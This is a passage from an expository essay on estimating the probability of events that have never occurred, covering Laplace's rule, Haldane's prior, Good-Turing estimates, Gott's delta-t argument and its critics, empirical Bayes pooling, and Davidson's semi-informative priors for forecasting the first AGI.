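The event can happen on the next trial only if the other hypothesis is true, which now has a probability of 1/12. If it is true, Laplace's rule gives the event a 1/12 chance on that trial. Multiplying the two gives 1/144, or 0.7%. After n trials without the event, the probability of "never" is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the chance of the event on the next trial is 1/(n + 2)².

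Haldane's forecast falls much faster than Laplace's as trials pass without an event. Doubling a long clean record halves the chance of an event on the next trial under Laplace's rule, but cuts it to a quarter under Haldane's prior. After ten clean trials, the chance of at least one event in the next ten is 48% under Laplace's rule and 4% under Haldane's prior.

The starting probability that the event never happens need not be one half. If it is w, the chance of the event on the next trial is (1 − w)/((n + 2)(nw + 1)). Haldane's own formula had 1 in the numerator instead of 1 − w, as Wagenmakers and colleagues point out. This is wrong because someone certain that the event never happens (w = 1) should give it no chance on the next trial, but Haldane's formula gives it a positive chance. The table shows how w affects the forecast after ten trials without the event.

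| Prior probability of "never" | Posterior probability of "never" | Chance on the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 55% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 92% | 0.7% |

In 1933, Jeffreys proposed a similar rule for a finite number of trials. It gives one third of the probability each to "never", "always" and "sometimes", and one clean trial rules out "always". Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider giving half the probability to "sometimes" and a quarter to each of the other two. After ten clean trials, the event then has a 1.3% chance of occurring on the next one, almost twice Haldane's figure.

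These choices matter more than the choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors, and forecasters cannot settle them from the clean record. A forecaster who in 2000 gave a 50% probability to the space station never having an evacuation would have raised it to 96% by November 2025 and put the chance of an evacuation in the next year at 0.14%, two months before one happened. Even in 2000 there was no good reason to think an evacuation could never happen, since people fall ill in orbit and a Soviet crew had already come home early. A large weight on "never" makes sense for something that would break a law of physics, such as a working perpetual motion machine. For an accident with a known mechanism, the weight should be close to zero, which gives a forecast similar to Laplace's.

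### How many outcomes are on the list

Laplace's rule starts at one half because it is based on two outcomes, the event happening or not happening. The economist John Maynard Keynes tested this kind of reasoning by asking whether people who know no Arabic should think every statement in Arabic as likely to be true as false. An event and its absence are often not comparable possibilities, so a forecaster may prefer to use a longer list of outcomes.

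If the list has k outcomes, all equally probable at the start, the rule becomes (s + 1)/(n + k) for an outcome that has occurred s times in n trials. An outcome that has never occurred therefore has a chance of 1/(n + k). Laplace and De Morgan knew this form before the English philosopher W. E. Johnson derived it in 1924 from two assumptions: that the order of the outcomes doesn't matter and that every set of totals is equally likely.

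The answer now depends on how the forecaster lists the possible outcomes. Suppose a station has operated for ten years without an evacuation. With two outcomes, "evacuation" and "no evacuation", the chance of an evacuation next year is 1/12, or 8.3%. Another forecaster, using the same record, lists four outcomes: a quiet year, a medical evacuation, an evacuation after a fire, and an evacuation after a collision with debris. Each kind of evacuation then has a chance of 1/14, so the chance of any evacuation is 3/14, or 21%. Listing several kinds of quiet year instead would lower the chance.

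One way to avoid this is to split the prior weight whenever an outcome splits. If "evacuation" starts with the weight of one imaginary occurrence, each of the three kinds gets a third of it, and the total chance stays at 1/12. The forecaster must still decide, without evidence, which outcomes deserve equal weight before any splitting. In *Characterizing Dirichlet priors*, Diniz, De Bock and Van Camp justify the family of priors behind these formulas using a principle they call partition invariance, together with other requirements. This family extends the beta distribution to several outcomes.

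Statisticians still disagree about which member of that family to use. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, looked for a single prior that would give reasonable results for every quantity of interest in a problem, including problems with several outcomes. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, argues that such a prior is inadequate when some outcomes have zero counts, and that statisticians should keep the uniform prior.

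Johnson later dropped the assumption that all sets of totals are equally likely. He assumed instead that the forecast for an outcome depends only on how often it has occurred (s) and on the number of trials (n). With three or more possible outcomes (k), the rule then becomes (s + c)/(n + kc), where c can be any positive number. The forecast for an outcome that has never occurred is therefore c/(n + kc). The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that forecasters who treat the trials as exchangeable will expect future frequencies to resemble past ones after enough observations, but may still give different probabilities. Some critics conclude that forecasters should give up ignorance priors.

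### Events of a kind nobody has seen

Any list may also leave something out. De Morgan discussed the case where the number of possible outcomes is unknown, which statisticians call the sampling of species problem, after a naturalist who keeps catching animals and wonders whether the next one will belong to a new species. The standard solution is the Good-Turing estimate, which the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. If n observations include N₁ kinds that have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about

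N₁/n.

For example, suppose a station's doctors have logged 60 medical problems, and six kinds of problem appear only once. The estimate is 6/60, or about a 10% chance that the next problem will be of a kind not yet in the log. If the order of the entries carries no information, any of the 60 was equally likely to be the latest. The latest entry was new to the doctors only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of six entries. It therefore had a 6 in 60 chance of being new, and the chance for the next problem is nearly the same.

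The estimate needs no prior and no list of possible outcomes, so it avoids the difficulty with k. But it gives one probability for all unseen kinds together, and a new kind of medical problem may be a mild rash or something that ends the mission. It also needs a varied record. Ten clean years are ten observations of the same kind, with no kind seen exactly once, so the estimated chance of anything new is 0/10, which gives a particular event that has never happened the same zero the forecaster was trying to replace.

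## Third view: let the age of a process predict its remaining duration

On the third view, a forecaster needs only the length of time that has passed without the event, not a count of trials or an opinion about the event's chance. The view comes from J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, who visited the Berlin Wall on a summer holiday in 1969. The wall was then eight years old, and Gott wondered how much longer it would stand. Gott recalled in *A grim reckoning* (1997) that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but he noticed that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, since he had not come to see anyone build the wall or tear it down.

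Gott therefore treated his visit as a random moment in the wall's existence, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half. When a quarter of the wall's life is over, its future is three times as long as its past. When three quarters are over, its future is one third as long as its past. Gott told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, in November 1989.

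Gott published the reasoning in *Nature* on May 27, 1993, and named it the delta-t argument, after physicists' notation for a time interval. It relies on the Copernican principle, the assumption that an observer's position is unlikely to be special. Its most famous use was to estimate how long the human species will survive.

The general formula takes only a few steps. Let T be the age of the process and L its total lifespan. If the observation comes at a random moment, the fraction T/L is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The remaining time is at least Y times the age exactly when T/L is at most 1/(1 + Y), so

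chance of lasting at least Y times the present age again = 1/(1 + Y).

With Y = 1, the process has a one-half chance of lasting at least as long again. For a 95% interval, Gott left out the first and last fortieths of the lifespan. At the start of the middle 95%, 1/40 of the lifespan is past and 39/40 is to come. At the end, the proportions are reversed. The 95% interval for the remaining time therefore runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age.

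### An event-free period as a process

A period without an event is also a process, which begins at the start date and ends when the event first occurs. Gott made several forecasts of this kind, but for events that had happened before, so the period began with the last occurrence. In 1996, when the Chicago White Sox baseball team had not won the World Series for 79 years, he gave a 95% chance that the team would not win in the next two years but would win before the year 5077, if it still existed. The New York Times printed this forecast in 2000, and the White Sox won in 2005.

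Gott (2007) describes a similar forecast about the stock market in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*. On October 20, 1999, the Dow Jones index had gone 723 days without a record one-day fall in points. Gott told a reporter to expect one between November 7, 1999 and the end of 2076, unless people stopped recording the index first. A new record fall came 177 days later.

If T years have passed without the event, setting Y = t/T in the formula gives the chance of t more years without it:

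T/(T + t).

In November 2010, the space station had gone ten years without a medical evacuation. The table shows what the formula implied.

| Confidence | Remaining time, as a multiple of the age | Remaining time for the station |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/3 to 3 | 3.3 to 30 years |
| 80% | 1/9 to 9 | 13 months to 90 years |
| 90% | 1/19 to 19 | 6 months to 190 years |
| 95% | 1/39 to 39 | 3 months to 390 years |

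The evacuation came about 15 years later, which was within all four intervals. The formula gave a 1/11 (9.1%) chance of an evacuation in the first year.

The conditions about the team's existence and the index's publication matter for any forecast of this type. In Gott's version, a process ends when it stops or when nobody is left to observe it. If NASA had retired the station without an evacuation, the clean period would have ended without the event. The formula gives the chance that the period ends either because the event happens or because it no longer can, so it overstates the chance of the event whenever the second is possible.

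### The Bayesian derivation

Getting from a random moment of observation to a forecast for a process of known age requires a prior for the total lifespan. P. Buch raised this objection in a letter to *Nature* in 1994, and Gott replied with a prior that leads to the same formula.

The prior density is proportional to 1/L. It gives equal probability to each order of magnitude, so a lifespan between 1 and 10 years is as likely as one between 10 and 100. Next comes the likelihood. If the lifespan is L and the observation comes at a random moment, the density for finding the process at age T is 1/L, provided that L is at least T. Otherwise it is zero. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to 1/L² for lifespans longer than T. The area under 1/L² from T to infinity is 1/T, so the posterior density is T/L², and the chance of at least t more years is

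∫ T/L² dL = T/(T + t), with L running from T + t to infinity.

The prior has infinite area, like Haldane's. Buch thought this made the formula unreasonable, but the posterior here is a valid distribution, which Gott considered sufficient.

Jeffreys had used the same prior in 1939 for a traveller who sees tram number 100 in an unfamiliar town and wants to estimate how many trams the town has. If the trams are numbered from 1 upwards, the prior and likelihood above give a 50% chance of at least 200 trams and a 10% chance of at least 1,000. Gott reached the same figures without a prior, because a random tram has a 50% chance of being in the first half of the fleet and a 10% chance of being in the first tenth.

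Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, find a better justification for the prior in the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose you misread a stopwatch as showing ten minutes and make a forecast, then notice that it shows ten years. If you know nothing about the process, you should keep the numbers in your forecast and change only the unit. Jaynes proved that only a prior proportional to 1/L gives this result.

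### The same answer as Laplace

Gott's formula is nearly the same as the one from Laplace's rule. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) on Laplace's rule and n/(n + m) on Gott's. For ten clean years, the chance of ten more is 52% on Laplace's rule and 50% on Gott's. In *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future*, Pisaturo considers Gott's arguments flawed but accepts that one of his conclusions is plausible and mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule.

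In continuous time the match is exact. Suppose the event has a constant but unknown hazard rate r, and give every positive rate the same prior density. The likelihood of T clean years is exp(−rT), so the posterior density is T × exp(−rT). The chance of t more clean years is the average of exp(−rt) over this posterior:

∫ exp(−rt) × T exp(−rT) dr = T/(T + t), with r running from 0 to infinity.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed this time-invariant rule in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. The posterior mean rate is 1/T, as if the event had happened once in T years. 95% of the posterior lies below 3.00/T, which is the Poisson bound from the first view. For the space station in November 2010, the mean is 0.1 a year.

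This second derivation requires neither a random visit nor the Copernican principle. It also explains how a forecast can improve while the process stays the same. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that a radioactive isotope with an unknown half-life does not become more stable over time, but the longer an atom of it survives, the more evidence there is against high decay rates.

Treating all positive rates alike gives implausibly high probabilities early in a record. One month after the first crew moved into the station, the formula would have given a 12/13, or 92%, chance of an evacuation in the next twelve months. Ord's version of the derivation avoids this by spreading the prior evenly from zero to a maximum rate. With a maximum of one evacuation a year, the probability after one month falls to 36%. After ten years without an evacuation, the maximum makes almost no difference,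 because rates that high are already very improbable.

### Broadway shows and world leaders

On the day his *Nature* paper appeared, Gott found listings for 44 plays and musicals running in New York and phoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been open. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the 95% limits. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and ran for another 10. *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. According to Ord, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the limits.

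Gott's larger test covered the 313 heads of state and heads of government in office on the same day. Assuming none of them stayed in office past the age of 100, the 95% interval was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. The success rate among the decided cases was 94.6%.

These results fit the claimed 95% well. A method that is right 95% of the time would make about 16 mistakes in 312 cases and have about a 10% chance of making none in 42 or 44, so the perfect score on Broadway was only slightly lucky. It is less clear what the tests show about the method. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique by the physicist Carlton Caves (2000), objects that the intervals are so wide that success is easy. The interval for *Cats*, for example, had an upper limit of 415 years.

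Caves suggests looking instead at the high probabilities the formula gives to very long survival. By November 1999, *Cats* had run for 6,263 days, and the formula gave it a 20% chance of running for at least another 68.6 years, but it closed in 2000.

### Calibration and accuracy

Ord shows that forecasts made from age alone are calibrated for any distribution of lifespans, as long as the observation times are random. This means that forecasts made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, and it is a more basic reason why the tests came out well.

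Suppose that everyone lives for exactly 80 years and that there are equal numbers of people at every age. Gott's 95% interval is right for everyone between the ages of 2 and 78, who make up 95% of the population. It is wrong for infants under 2, whose remaining years are more than 39 times their current age, and for people over 78, whose remaining years are less than 1/39 of their current age. The claim that a person has a 50% chance of living as long again is also right on average, because half the population is under 40.

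Yet the 50% figure is useless for any one of these people. A 20-year-old is certain to live another 20 years, and a 60-year-old is certain not to live another 60. The errors cancel out only across the whole population.

The same thing happens with real lifespans, which vary. Ord shows that if you estimated everyone's remaining life once a year and always guessed their present age, half of your guesses would be too high and half too low. They would also often be wrong by decades, since the method gives a newborn almost no time and an 80-year-old another 80 years. Guessing the median remaining life at each age is also calibrated, and it gives the smallest average error. The two methods agree at every age only when the chance of living to a given age is inversely proportional to that age, as in Gott's posterior.

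Someone with a clean record is in the same position as the 60-year-old. Because the length of the record is known, the forecast has to be good for records of that length rather than on average over all lengths.

### Caves's objection and the bet on dogs

Caves centers his criticism on the prior for the lifespan. He accepts Gott's formula for a process that is under way but whose age is unknown, since any split between past and future is then equally likely, whatever the prior. But without an age to put into it, the formula can't give a remaining duration. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on the prior.

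One of his examples is a prisoner in a room that will fill with poison gas 30 minutes after a timer starts. The prisoner wakes to find that the timer has been running for 20 minutes, and so knows that exactly ten remain. Gott's formula instead gives a probability of two thirds that at least ten minutes remain and one in five that at least 80 do.

Gott would not use the formula here, since he says that better information should replace it. Caves objects to the formula even without such information. The chance that an observer at a random moment finds a process under way is proportional to its lifespan L. Gott's Bayesian derivation multiplies the prior by 1/L to account for the random moment within the process, but it leaves out this factor of L, which would cancel the 1/L. With the factor included, the posterior is the prior with all lifespans shorter than T removed, rescaled so that the probabilities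 add up to one. Learning that the Berlin Wall was eight years old should therefore have ruled out lifespans under eight years without changing the relative probabilities of longer ones.

Bostrom makes the same point in *The Doomsday Argument* and states when Gott's calculation would be right. The observer must have been unable to look before the process began or after it ended. Gott could have gone to Berlin in 1959 or 1999 and found no wall, so his visit did not meet this condition.

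Gott's reply uses the tram problem. Critics had argued that Jeffreys's answer should change because a person's hometown is likely to be larger than a random town, and so probably has more trams. Gott agreed that it should if the traveller knew how town sizes were distributed. But if the traveller does not know even the typical size, weighting towns by population still leaves a prior proportional to 1/n for the number of trams. Monton and Kierland defend Gott similarly. They argue that his prior can describe the processes that exist now, in which case it already allows for the greater chance of encountering long ones.

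Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, agrees that the formula is correct if the prior for all processes, past, present and future, is proportional to 1/L². Weighting that prior by L gives 1/L for processes now under way, which is the prior that Monton and Kierland defend. A constant hazard rate also gives the 1/L² prior if every rate is equally likely, because the density of the lifespan is then the integral of r × exp(−rL) over all r. A forecaster who accepts an even prior for the hazard rate can therefore use T/(T + t) without disagreeing with Caves.

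Caves thinks such a prior is reasonable only when the process has no identifiable time scale, meaning no typical length of time over which such things tend to end. Human institutions usually have one, because the people who run them retire and die. His example is *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. One alternative gives the journal a constant hazard rate of 1 in 60 per year, based roughly on a human lifetime. Another has the hazard rate fall with age, but more slowly than in Gott's formula.

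| Chance that *Nature* lasts at least | Gott's formula | Constant hazard | Slowly falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 more years | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| 492 more years | 20% | 0.03% | 2.9% |

The comparison shows how much the long-range forecast depends on the assumed time scale, even though all three models start from the same age. Caves does not claim that either alternative is correct.

Gott answers that a rough estimate can be correct even when a finer one exists. He compares the formula to a telescope that locates an X-ray source within a large square of sky, while a better telescope locates it within a smaller square inside the first. When Gott's paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been US president for 127 days. The formula predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The records of earlier presidents gave a range of 72 to 4,295 days, and combining those records with the constitutional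 rules gave 226 to 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared, just inside the narrowest range.

The analogy works for Clinton but not for the prisoner. The formula implied a good chance that the prisoner had more time left than was possible, so better information would have corrected the forecast as well as made it more precise.

In December 1999, Caves compiled a notarized list of the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. He also offered Gott a bet on each of the six dogs over ten years old, staking $1,000 at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favor that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's formula, each dog had a 50% chance of living that long, so Gott could expect to gain $3,000 from the six bets, with only an 11% chance of losing money.

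Gott replied "I don't do bets", according to Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). He said the bet was biased and his formula would work for a dog picked at random from the list. Only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, had any real chance of outliving the 95% limits, so he expected the formula to be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs. By June 2008, all six old dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

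Gott's intervals were likely to do well over the whole list of dogs, but Caves was right that the 50% figure was badly wrong for the old ones. Caves's bet is closer to the problem of a clean record, where the forecaster knows the age and has to act on it. But old dogs are an unusually hard case for Gott's method, because people know roughly how long dogs live. No comparable data exist on the time before a first nuclear exchange or a first accident with a new technology.

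### Weddings and other special moments

Gott named a case where the formula fails. A wedding guest should not use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guest came to see it begin. One minute after the vows, the formula would give the couple a 50% chance of separating within the next minute.

Monton and Kierland trace the problem to a selection effect, which arises when the way people come to make an observation limits what they can observe. They imagine a park where all geysers erupt either for an hour or for many years, and visitors do not know which. A tour bus brings visitors to see an eruption start and leaves after a few minutes. The visitors would have seen the same thing in either case, so the fact that the eruption has just begun is no evidence that it will stop soon. If they had come across a geyser by chance and found that it had just started erupting, that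 would have been evidence for the shorter eruptions.

A moment can be special without causing this problem. Suppose a ranger takes you to see a geyser during the one brief phase when it shoots purple liquid. If you have no idea whether that phase comes early or late in the eruption, the timing gives you no information about how long the eruption will last. Monton and Kierland think Gott's argument still applies in this case.

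A stranger who came across a one-minute-old marriage by chance should not use the formula either. Most people know enough about marriages to be almost certain that this one will last another minute.

Clean records often involve both difficulties. Someone who asks about the first accident at a power plant on its opening day is like the wedding guest, and the formula will give far too high a probability of an accident soon. In other cases people ask about an event because it seems close, as they might about nuclear war during a crisis. They are then probably asking nearer to the end of the clean period than they would at a random moment, and the formula may give too low a probability.

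### Consistent updating and endless processes

Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, raised two more objections that matter for clean records. One was that some versions of the argument conflict with Bayesian updating, in which each posterior becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. Gott seems not to do this, since he starts again from the same prior each time he uses the formula.

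Monton later changed his mind, adding a note to the paper in 2005 that he now thought Gott's argument "mostly right". His article with Kierland shows that reapplying the formula as time passes gives consistent results. For example, after ten years without the event, the chance of ten more is 10/20, or one half. If those pass without it too, the chance of another 20 is 20/40, again one half. The chance of both is therefore one quarter, the same as the original formula gives for all 30 years at once, 10/(10 + 30).

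The other objection was that Gott assumes without justification that the process will end. No moment can be a random point in an infinite lifespan, because equal probability cannot be given to every part of an endless stretch of time. Gott answers with the example of *Cats*, whose slogan was "Now and Forever". If the show had run forever, nearly all its observers would have lived so late that it seemed almost as old as the universe. An observer in 1993, when the show was less than 11 years old, would then have been very special.

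That answer is weak for events that may be impossible. Suppose that no perpetual motion machine can ever work. Anyone who checks, at any date, will still find that the world has gone only a finite time without one. That finding is therefore no reason to expect that one will eventually work.

The second view's remedy of giving "never" its own prior probability doesn't combine easily with Gott's formula. A prior that is even over all positive hazard rates has an infinite total, so it can't be weighed against the probability of "never". Ord's maximum rate solves this, but the result then depends on the maximum. If "never" starts at 50% and the maximum is one event a year, ten years without the event raise it to 91%. With a maximum of one event in ten years, they raise it only to 61%, because a decade without the event is more likely at lower rates.

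### What Monton and Kierland defend

Monton and Kierland argue that in many circumstances a greater age makes a longer future more likely, though they do not defend every forecast Gott has made. They ask the reader to imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees two of them erupting. According to signs, one has been erupting for ten minutes and the other for ten years. The visitor would hardly be surprised if the first stopped now, but it would be remarkable to arrive just as the second one stopped. Before reading the signs, the visitor had no reason to expect one to last longer than the other, so the difference in expectation must come from their ages.

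The philosopher Elliott Sober rejects this. He considers it an empirical claim that the present is a random moment in the life of a process, and thinks someone without data should collect some. For all the visitor knows, most geysers last slightly more than ten years and the old one was due to stop. Monton and Kierland reply that this is one possibility among many, and that in most of the others the end of the old geyser would be surprising. They concede that Sober's refusal to forecast is not irrational, but they think few people could keep to it in practice. Their reply supports the direction of the forecast better than its exact size. Brian Weatherson objected to getting precise probabilities from so little data in *Against the Copernicans* (Crooked Timber, 2007).

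Monton and Kierland agree that the exact formula rarely applies, because people nearly always know something about how long a process can last. No geyser will outlast the sun, for instance, and that alone breaks the rule that the same numbers should hold for minutes and for billions of years. They therefore keep the Bayesian method but change the prior. For marriages, this still predicts more remaining time for the couple who have been together longer, though the numbers differ from Gott's, but for adult humans, greater age means less time left. Forecasters usually get the new prior from the record of similar processes.

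## Fourth view: take the starting probability from comparable cases

On the fourth view, knowledge of comparable cases belongs in the prior. The forecaster takes a starting probability from similar cases whose outcomes are known, then lowers it to account for the event not having happened so far. Winkler and colleagues did this when they based their prior for a new contrast agent on the risk of the old one. The time-invariant rule leaves such knowledge out. Davidson illustrates this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* with a one-month-old building. The rule gives a 50% chance that the building will be gone within another month, although anyone asking already knows that most buildings last far longer.

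The starting probability can matter more than the record. In another of Davidson's examples, a traveller has spent ten days in an unfamiliar country without seeing rain. Laplace's rule starts at 1/2 and gives a 1/12 chance of rain the next day. If the traveller had expected a dry country and started at 1/50, the same ten days would give a 1/60 chance, one-fifth of Laplace's estimate.

### Pooling the records of similar machines

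This approach suits reliability engineering because a plant or an industry often runs many machines of nearly the same design. Suppose a company has ten pumps that have each run for ten years. Five have never failed, three have failed once, one has failed three times and one has failed four times. Taken alone, a pump that has never failed has an observed rate of zero and an upper limit of 0.3 failures a year. But the ten pumps together have had ten failures in 100 pump-years, or 0.1 a year, and the pumps that have never failed are probably not very different from the rest.

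How far its estimate should move toward the average depends on how much the pumps really differ. If they all had the same failure rate, their counts would still vary by luck, with a variance about equal to the mean count of 1. The actual variance is 2. Engineers attribute the excess to real differences between pumps, and choose the gamma prior that would produce it. When every machine has run for T years, with a mean count m and a variance V, the parameters are

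α = m²/(V − m) and β = αT/m.

Here α is 1 and β is 10, so the prior counts as much as observing one failure in ten years. Adding a pump's own record gives an estimated failure rate of (1 + failures)/(10 + 10) per year.

| Pump's record over ten years | Yearly rate from its own record | Yearly rate after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 failure | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 failures | 0.30 | 0.20 |
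| 4 failures | 0.40 | 0.25 |

For a pump with no failures, 95% of the posterior lies below 0.15 failures a year, half the rule of three's limit. Using comparable cases helps more when the record is short. A new pump of the same design with one failure-free year gets an estimated rate of 1/11, or about 0.09 failures a year, while the time-invariant rule would give one failure a year.

Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes, because the prior comes from data. It treats the fitted prior as exactly right, although ten pumps are too few to establish it. Hierarchical Bayes addresses this by giving the prior's parameters a prior. Suppose the engineers also consider Gamma(4, 40), which has the same average rate but assumes the pumps are more alike, and give the two candidates equal weight. The record of all ten pumps is about 1.6 times as probable under Gamma(1, 10), so the weight on that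 prior rises to 61%. A clean pump's estimated rate is 0.05 under Gamma(1, 10) and 0.08 under Gamma(4, 40), and the weighted average is 0.062. Real analyses average over a continuous range of parameters instead of two candidates.

Both methods require at least one failure in the pool. If none of the ten pumps had failed, the fitted average would be zero, and the engineers would face the original problem with 100 failure-free years instead of ten. The pumps must also be alike in the ways that affect their failure rates. If one pump handles seawater and the others fresh water, pooling may move its estimate toward the wrong average.

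### Everyday predictions of lifespans and film grosses

People seem to use comparable cases without any formulas. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, the cognitive scientists Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) gave students one figure about something unfinished and asked them to predict the total. For example, a student might read a film's takings so far and predict its final gross, or read a man's age and predict his lifespan. Other questions were about the lengths of poems, film running times, cake baking times, the terms of US representatives and the reigns of pharaohs.

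Griffiths and Tenenbaum then found the real distribution of totals in each domain and used it as the prior, in place of Gott's all-purpose one. Like Gott, they assumed that the observation came at a random point in the total. They took the median of the posterior as the best Bayesian guess.

The shape of the distribution determines how the best guess should depend on the figure given. Lifespans cluster around an average, so the best guess for a young man is close to that average, and for a man of 96 it is only a few years more than his age. Film grosses have no typical size, and a few are enormous, so the best guess is roughly a fixed multiple of what the film has earned so far, as in Gott's formula. For terms in Congress, the best guess adds a roughly constant number of years to the time already served.

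The students' median predictions followed the right pattern in most domains and were often close to the best guess. Their predictions for pharaohs' reigns followed the right pattern but were too long. Their predictions for old men's lifespans were much better than those from Gott's formula, which gives a man of 96 a 50% chance of living to 192. These results are good evidence that ordinary knowledge of a subject can supply a usable prior, and that people adapt their predictions to the subject.

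The evidence is weaker for any single forecaster, because the medians combine many people's answers. In a reply, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed that the medians would be about as accurate if each student had drawn on only two past cases. The original study also provides little evidence about forecasting events that have never happened. Thousands of films have finished their runs and billions of people have died, so the students had examples of what they were predicting. Someone forecasting a first nuclear exchange has to start by deciding which other events resemble it.

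### Davidson's framework for the first AGI

Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, faced that problem when forecasting the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, published in March 2021. The forecast defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since received only yearly reports on the resources going into AI research and on whether AGI existed yet.

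The forecast depends on four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial produces AGI. The number of virtual successes determines how fast failures lower the chance of AGI on later trials. Failures are counted from the start date, which Davidson usually set at 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. The last input is the definition of a trial, and the simplest choice is a calendar year.

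These inputs define a beta prior. With v virtual successes and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the prior is Beta(v, vN − v), because its mean is then v/(vN), or 1/N. After n failures, the mean becomes v/(vN + n). Dividing the top and bottom by v gives Davidson's update formula:

chance on the next trial = 1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1, and the Jeffreys prior has N = 2 and v = 0.5.

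Davidson's preferred values were a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success. After 50 failures, the chance on the next trial is 1/(300 + 50/1) = 1/350. Half a century without AGI lowers the chance by only a seventh, from 0.33% to 0.29%, because the prior already gave 50 failures in a row a probability of 86%.

The same failures lower the estimate more when there are fewer virtual successes. Davidson compared several values with a starting probability of 1/100 a year. After 50 failures, the estimate is 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson thought 1/600 was too large a drop, since 50 failures in a row are not very surprising at that starting probability. Ten virtual successes would suit someone who had many close precedents and was already confident about the difficulty. Davidson had no such precedents and preferred values between 0.5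 and 1.

With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(N − 1 + n + m).

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 16 more years would pass by the end of 2036. The chance of AGI in that period was therefore 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

### Why Davidson rejected a 50% start

Laplace's rule gives 16/(1 + 64 + 16), or 20%, for the same period. Davidson objected that this figure depends on an absurd starting point, because in 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. People knew before AI research began that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it has not arrived so far, whereas Davidson's framework also allows for the difficulty of the project. The rule's results also depend on the length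 of a trial, since it gives the first trial a 50% chance whether it lasts a month or a year. Davidson avoided this by setting the first-trial probability to match the chance of success over a fixed period, such as a century.

If a forecaster thinks that AGI may be impossible, a high starting probability can, oddly, lead to a lower forecast later. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave impossibility a 20% probability and used Laplace's rule for the rest. The rule made 64 years of failure very unlikely, so by 2020 the probability of impossibility would have passed 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would have been below 2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead, the probability of impossibility would have risen only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would have been 6.3%.

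### Choosing the comparable cases

Davidson used four groups of cases, or reference classes, to limit the first-trial probability for a calendar year.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Davidson's view of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field has tried to build | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading | Most informative |
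| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson listed 11 successful ambitious technologies, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, so the 1/300 estimate includes a correction for them. That estimate implies a 25% chance of success within 100 years of effort. Transformative developments have been very rare, and AGI in particular must be less likely than a transformative development of any kind, so this class limits the probability. The class of current projects provides a check on the method, because the starting probabilities would be too high if the same reasoning, applied to every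 ambitious technology that people are working on, predicted a very large number of breakthroughs.

The conjectures have the best data. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. But Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI, so he had to trade off good data against relevance, which the engineers with ten pumps did not have to do. He called all four arguments "fairly weak" and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

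### How far each input moved the forecast

The table starts from the 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| First-trial probability of 1/1,000 | 1.5% |
| First-trial probability of 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 0.5 virtual successes | 3.6% |
| Start date of 2000 | 4.8% |
| Trial: a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far | 8% |
| Trial: a 1% increase in the most computation used to develop one AI system | 15% |

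The number of virtual successes and the start date matter little here, because they only change the effect of past failures, which is already small. They matter more when the first-trial probability is higher. At 1/100, for example, moving the start date to 2000 raises the forecast from 8.9% to 12%.

The other definitions of a trial raise the forecast because AI research was growing unusually fast. Davidson estimated its growth at 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for US research as a whole, so each year contained more trials than it would in a typical field. The computation used for the largest systems was growing faster still. However, part of the rise to 15% occurs because Davidson gave half the weight in that estimate to models with a much later start date.

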